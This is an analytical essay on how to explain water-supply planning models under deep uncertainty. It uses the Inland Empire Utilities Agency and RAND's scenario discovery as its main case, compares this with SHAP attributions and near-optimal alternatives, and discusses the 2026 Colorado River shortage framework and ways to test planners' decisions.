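A SHAP chart could explain the cost in one of the 200 futures, for instance by attributing $300 million of it to low rainfall. That would help a planner who expected that future, but the planners at IEUA had no reason to pick one. According to Lempert, climate models projected changes in winter rainfall by 2030 ranging from a 19% fall to an 8% rise.

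Relying on the median forecast can hide the need for a decision. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher, Raucher and Kaatz, 2015) reports that United Utilities, a British water company, needed no new supplies before 2040 under its median projection but would have needed some by 2020 under the 75th percentile. Even a faithful explanation of the median forecast would not have shown the company that it might need new supplies so soon.

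SHAP's even split of joint effects is also misleading here. If a plan costs an extra $900 million only when low rainfall, low imports and low percolation all occur, SHAP attributes $300 million to each, compared with a future in which none occurs. Yet preventing any one of them would save the full $900 million. The rule shows this because it applies only when all three conditions are met.

A planner can use the rule to strengthen the plan where it is weak. She can also use the rule's conditions as signposts, which are measurements the agency monitors to see when it should change course. IEUA's options included both approaches. If it kept its plan but added water efficiency and captured more storm water whenever its five-year average reserves fell too low, failures dropped from about 120 to 30. Immediately adopting every proposed improvement removed nearly all of them, but RAND warns that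 this could take a lot of staff time and political capital, which the model left out.

### Four workshops

The RAND team also studied how people at the agency responded to different ways of presenting uncertainty. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the first workshops. Participants in the workshop series included the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community representatives, and they answered surveys during the sessions.

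The first three workshops compared three approaches:

- **Traditional scenarios.** The team crossed two climates with success or failure in meeting the plan's goals. In the wetter climate there were no shortages. In the hotter, drier one, shortages occurred in 19% of years if the agency met its goals and 42% if it missed them.
- **Probabilities.** If the agency met its goals and the climate probabilities were right, the chance of a shortage was only 7%.
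- **Scenario discovery.** Participants saw the conditions under which the plan would fail.

Raucher and colleagues report that the group rejected the 7% very early on because it didn't believe the probabilities behind it. The survey results for the other two, as Lempert summarises them, were:

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
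| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The result in the last row is a serious problem for an explanation, particularly when elected officials must approve the spending. The result in the middle row is surprising, since the method's main advantage is supposed to be that it helps improve the plan.

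The fourth workshop compared displays of the results. Participants preferred scatter plots, in which each dot was one future, to histograms. Afterwards, 35% said the consequences of bad climate change for the agency seemed more serious than before, 40% thought bad outcomes were more likely, and 75% were more confident that the planners could manage the effects.

Lempert presents these shifts as evidence that the analysis was effective, but they show only that it was persuasive. Dots on a scatter plot show what could happen, not how likely it is, so they are a poor reason to think bad outcomes are more likely. People tend to judge an event as more probable once they have pictured it in detail. The 40% may have corrected an estimate that was too low, but the survey can't show that. The rise in confidence is just as ambiguous, as it was among the fraud analysts.

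### Did the agency decide differently?

Accounts of how the analysis affected IEUA's decisions conflict. Lempert's slides state that it helped IEUA decide to invest more in efficiency soon, then monitor and adapt. Seven years later, drawing on an interview with Richard Atwater, the agency's general manager at the time, Raucher and colleagues wrote that decision-makers used the results to expand and accelerate water reuse and groundwater desalination. But on the same page they explain that IEUA went back to ordinary scenario planning, partly because the additional analysis "did not affect their final decision".

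The agency may have already favoured such investments and used the analysis to justify them, which would reconcile these statements. According to RAND's summary, IEUA used the results to show partner agencies the benefits of its existing plan and to argue for going further, which gives this reading some support. The agency also expected many local options, including efficiency, to be cheaper than imported water. If they were cheaper, they were worth having in almost any climate, and the agency did not need an explanation of climate risk to choose them.

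Atwater was unsure whether support for the plan grew because of the results or because a respected organisation had led the discussion. He thought the process mattered more than the analytic tool. No similar agency held the meetings without the analysis, so the explanation's effect on behaviour is unknown.

### Causes that the modeller wrote down

Short-term forecasts can often rely on predictive associations, but long-term planners need a causal model with stated assumptions, partly because they are choosing interventions. IEUA, for example, wanted to know what effect more recycling would have, but its records contained very little recycling to learn from.

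Future conditions may also differ from anything on record. One of IEUA's options was to expand a scheme that provides extra water in dry years. RAND found that this would help in temporary droughts but not if rainfall declined permanently. A model trained on past droughts, all of which ended, could easily have learned that such schemes work and recommended one for a permanently drier climate. A simulation that tracks how water stores fill and empty can show how the scheme would perform in each case.

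Planners also get almost no feedback between big commitments, such as treatment plants, so they have to examine the model's reasoning before making each one.

The causal relationships in a simulation are assumptions. The RAND team set the model's inputs, so it could see how each one affected the results, much as in an experiment. But real groundwater may behave differently, and running 200 futures, or even 200,000, won't reveal this if every run contains the same mistake.

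For example, the team priced a shortage at what the agency would probably pay for extra imported water in a drought, about 2.5 times the current price of imports. This assumes that somebody has water to sell. In a drought across the south-west, every neighbouring agency might want the same water, and some futures could cost much more than the team estimated. A planner can challenge this assumption only if the explanation includes it. A useful list of assumptions would give the source of each one and how far it could be wrong before the preferred plan changed.

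### Plans that cost almost the same

Planners often ask why a model chose one plan over another. Sometimes the honest answer is that it hardly mattered. Near-optimal alternatives make this visible. The modeller finds the cheapest plan, x*, then searches for plans that are as different from it as possible but cost only slightly more:

maximise d(x, x*), such that C(x) ≤ (1 + ε) C(x*).

Here d measures how different two plans are, C is cost and ε is the extra the planner will accept, such as 5%.

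Suppose an agency needs 100,000 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). It can save up to 30,000 through efficiency, recycle up to 50,000, import up to 60,000 and desalinate up to 30,000. Each thousand acre-feet costs $2 million from efficiency, $5 million from recycling, $5.5 million from imports and $6 million from desalination. These figures are invented. The table shows amounts in thousands of acre-feet.

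| Plan | Efficiency | Recycling | Imports | Desalination | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 | $420m |
| More imports | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 | $435m |
| No imports | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 | $430m |

Every plan within 5% of the cheapest includes at least 24,000 acre-feet of efficiency, while recycling ranges from 9,000 to 50,000. The planner learns that she needs efficiency to keep costs near the minimum but can negotiate over how much recycling to include. She also learns that avoiding imports altogether costs only $10 million more, which may be worth paying if scenario discovery has shown that losing imports would make the plan fail.

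This kind of explanation leaves room for goals that the model omits, such as public opposition to drinking recycled water. It also avoids false precision, since nobody knows costs over 30 years to within 5%. But the alternatives are near-optimal only under one set of assumptions, so the agency should also test them under many possible futures. The plan that is cheapest by $10 million in one future may be the most vulnerable if conditions change.

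### Cost, complexity and the choice of futures

IEUA found robust decision making expensive and hard to interpret. It needed more computing power than most utilities have, and decision-makers needed a consultant to explain the charts, including the scatter plots they had preferred. California's Department of Water Resources told Raucher and colleagues that the method took longer to set up and required more technical skill.

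The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, a wholesaler with 26 member agencies, added the method to its 2010 plan more easily because it had spent some 25 years developing a simulation of its own system. Some of its decision-makers also feared that the analysis was too complex, but many thousands of runs produced practical signposts, such as demand growing disproportionately in hot, dry areas while temperature and rainfall changed in particular ways. An agency without such a model can still apply the principle by working through a dozen contrasting futures on a spreadsheet and writing down what the failures have in common.

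When the team at IEUA expanded the analysis to over 2,000 sets of conditions, they could no longer find a small set of key threats. That may have been a true finding about the plan, but it gave the agency nothing specific to watch. Programs that build decision trees often score better than PRIM on coverage and density. But according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), they tend to need so many separate regions that the result is hard to interpret, and studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

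The choice of futures is a more fundamental objection, because it can change the headline failure rate. RAND's "120 of 200" counts only futures with declining rainfall, and the plan did well when rainfall held steady or increased. Adding 200 wetter futures with no failures would have cut the failure rate from 60% to 30% without changing the plan. The rule would still pick out the same dry futures, with the same coverage and density. Changing the $3.75 billion limit, however, could change the rule as well as the failure rate.

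Analysts can reply that every forecast involves such choices and that this method at least makes them visible. That reply holds only if critics can run the model with their own futures and limits.

### The Colorado River in 2026

These methods have since been applied to a much larger decision, how to share the Colorado River's water in shortages. The river supplies about 40 million people, and the current rules for shortages expire at the end of 2026. In an earlier study of the river, analysts simulated over 24,000 futures. Lempert (2020) shows the results on a map whose axes are the average flow over 50 years and the flow in the driest eight-year period. A planner can work out both figures for any long flow record or projection and see where it falls on the map.

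In *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's big dams, judged each option for the new rules by how well it met its goals across a broad range of river flows, and by which flows were likely to make it fail. The bureau argues that planning around assumed risks can lead to needlessly expensive or austere decisions if the future turns out better than expected. Callihan (2026) reports in *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* that the final assessment simulated each option with 400 sequences of river flow.

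The choice of future scenarios was controversial here too. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports criticism that the draft's flow estimates did not account for the water scarcity climate change could bring.

In August the US Department of the Interior adopted a framework that runs to 2036, with detailed operating rules for two years at a time. Under the framework, annual releases from Lake Powell, one of the two main reservoirs, can range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet. As in IEUA's plan with updates, the government has fixed how it will decide and will set the amounts when it knows more about the flow.

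The seven states that share the river did not reach an agreement despite the analysis. National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) reports that Nevada sued within days, alleging among other things that the government had failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives. Knowing the conditions under which a plan fails isn't enough to decide who should go without water, and a state that expects to lose out has good reason to attack the assumptions.

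### Testing an explanation before 2040

Waiting for the outcome would be a poor test even for a patient planner, because only one future occurs. Suppose she thinks her plan is equally likely to have a 5% or a 20% chance of failing over 30 years. If 30 years pass without a failure, the probability that the chance of failure was 5% rises only from 50% to 54%.

A plan may also succeed for reasons unrelated to its merits. Lempert's 2008 slides gave IEUA's population as 800,000, with possible growth of 300,000 by 2025. IEUA's *Climate Change Action Plan* (2019) gives about 875,000, well behind that pace. Slower growth means less demand, which could make almost any plan from 2005 look successful.

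Researchers could instead test planners' decisions against simulated futures. Planners from several agencies would receive the same plan and budget. A random half would see a forecast with SHAP values, and the others would see the failure rule and the list of assumptions. Each planner would choose which improvements to buy, and the researchers would count how often the improved plans failed in futures they had not used to find the rule. To test whether planners examine the model as well as follow it, the researchers could plant a wrong assumption, such as groundwater that refills twice as fast as measurements suggest, and record who objects.

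This would be closer to a real decision than a survey about usefulness, but the choices could be scored only against a model. Past records can partly check the model itself. A team could, for example, build it with data up to 1990 and compare its simulated groundwater levels with those measured later. That would catch some errors, but not those that appear only in a climate nobody has measured.

Signposts make it possible to test behaviour earlier. IEUA updates its plan every five years, so at each update someone could check whether staff had measured the reserves, whether the reserves had fallen below the threshold and, if so, whether the agency had done what it said it would.
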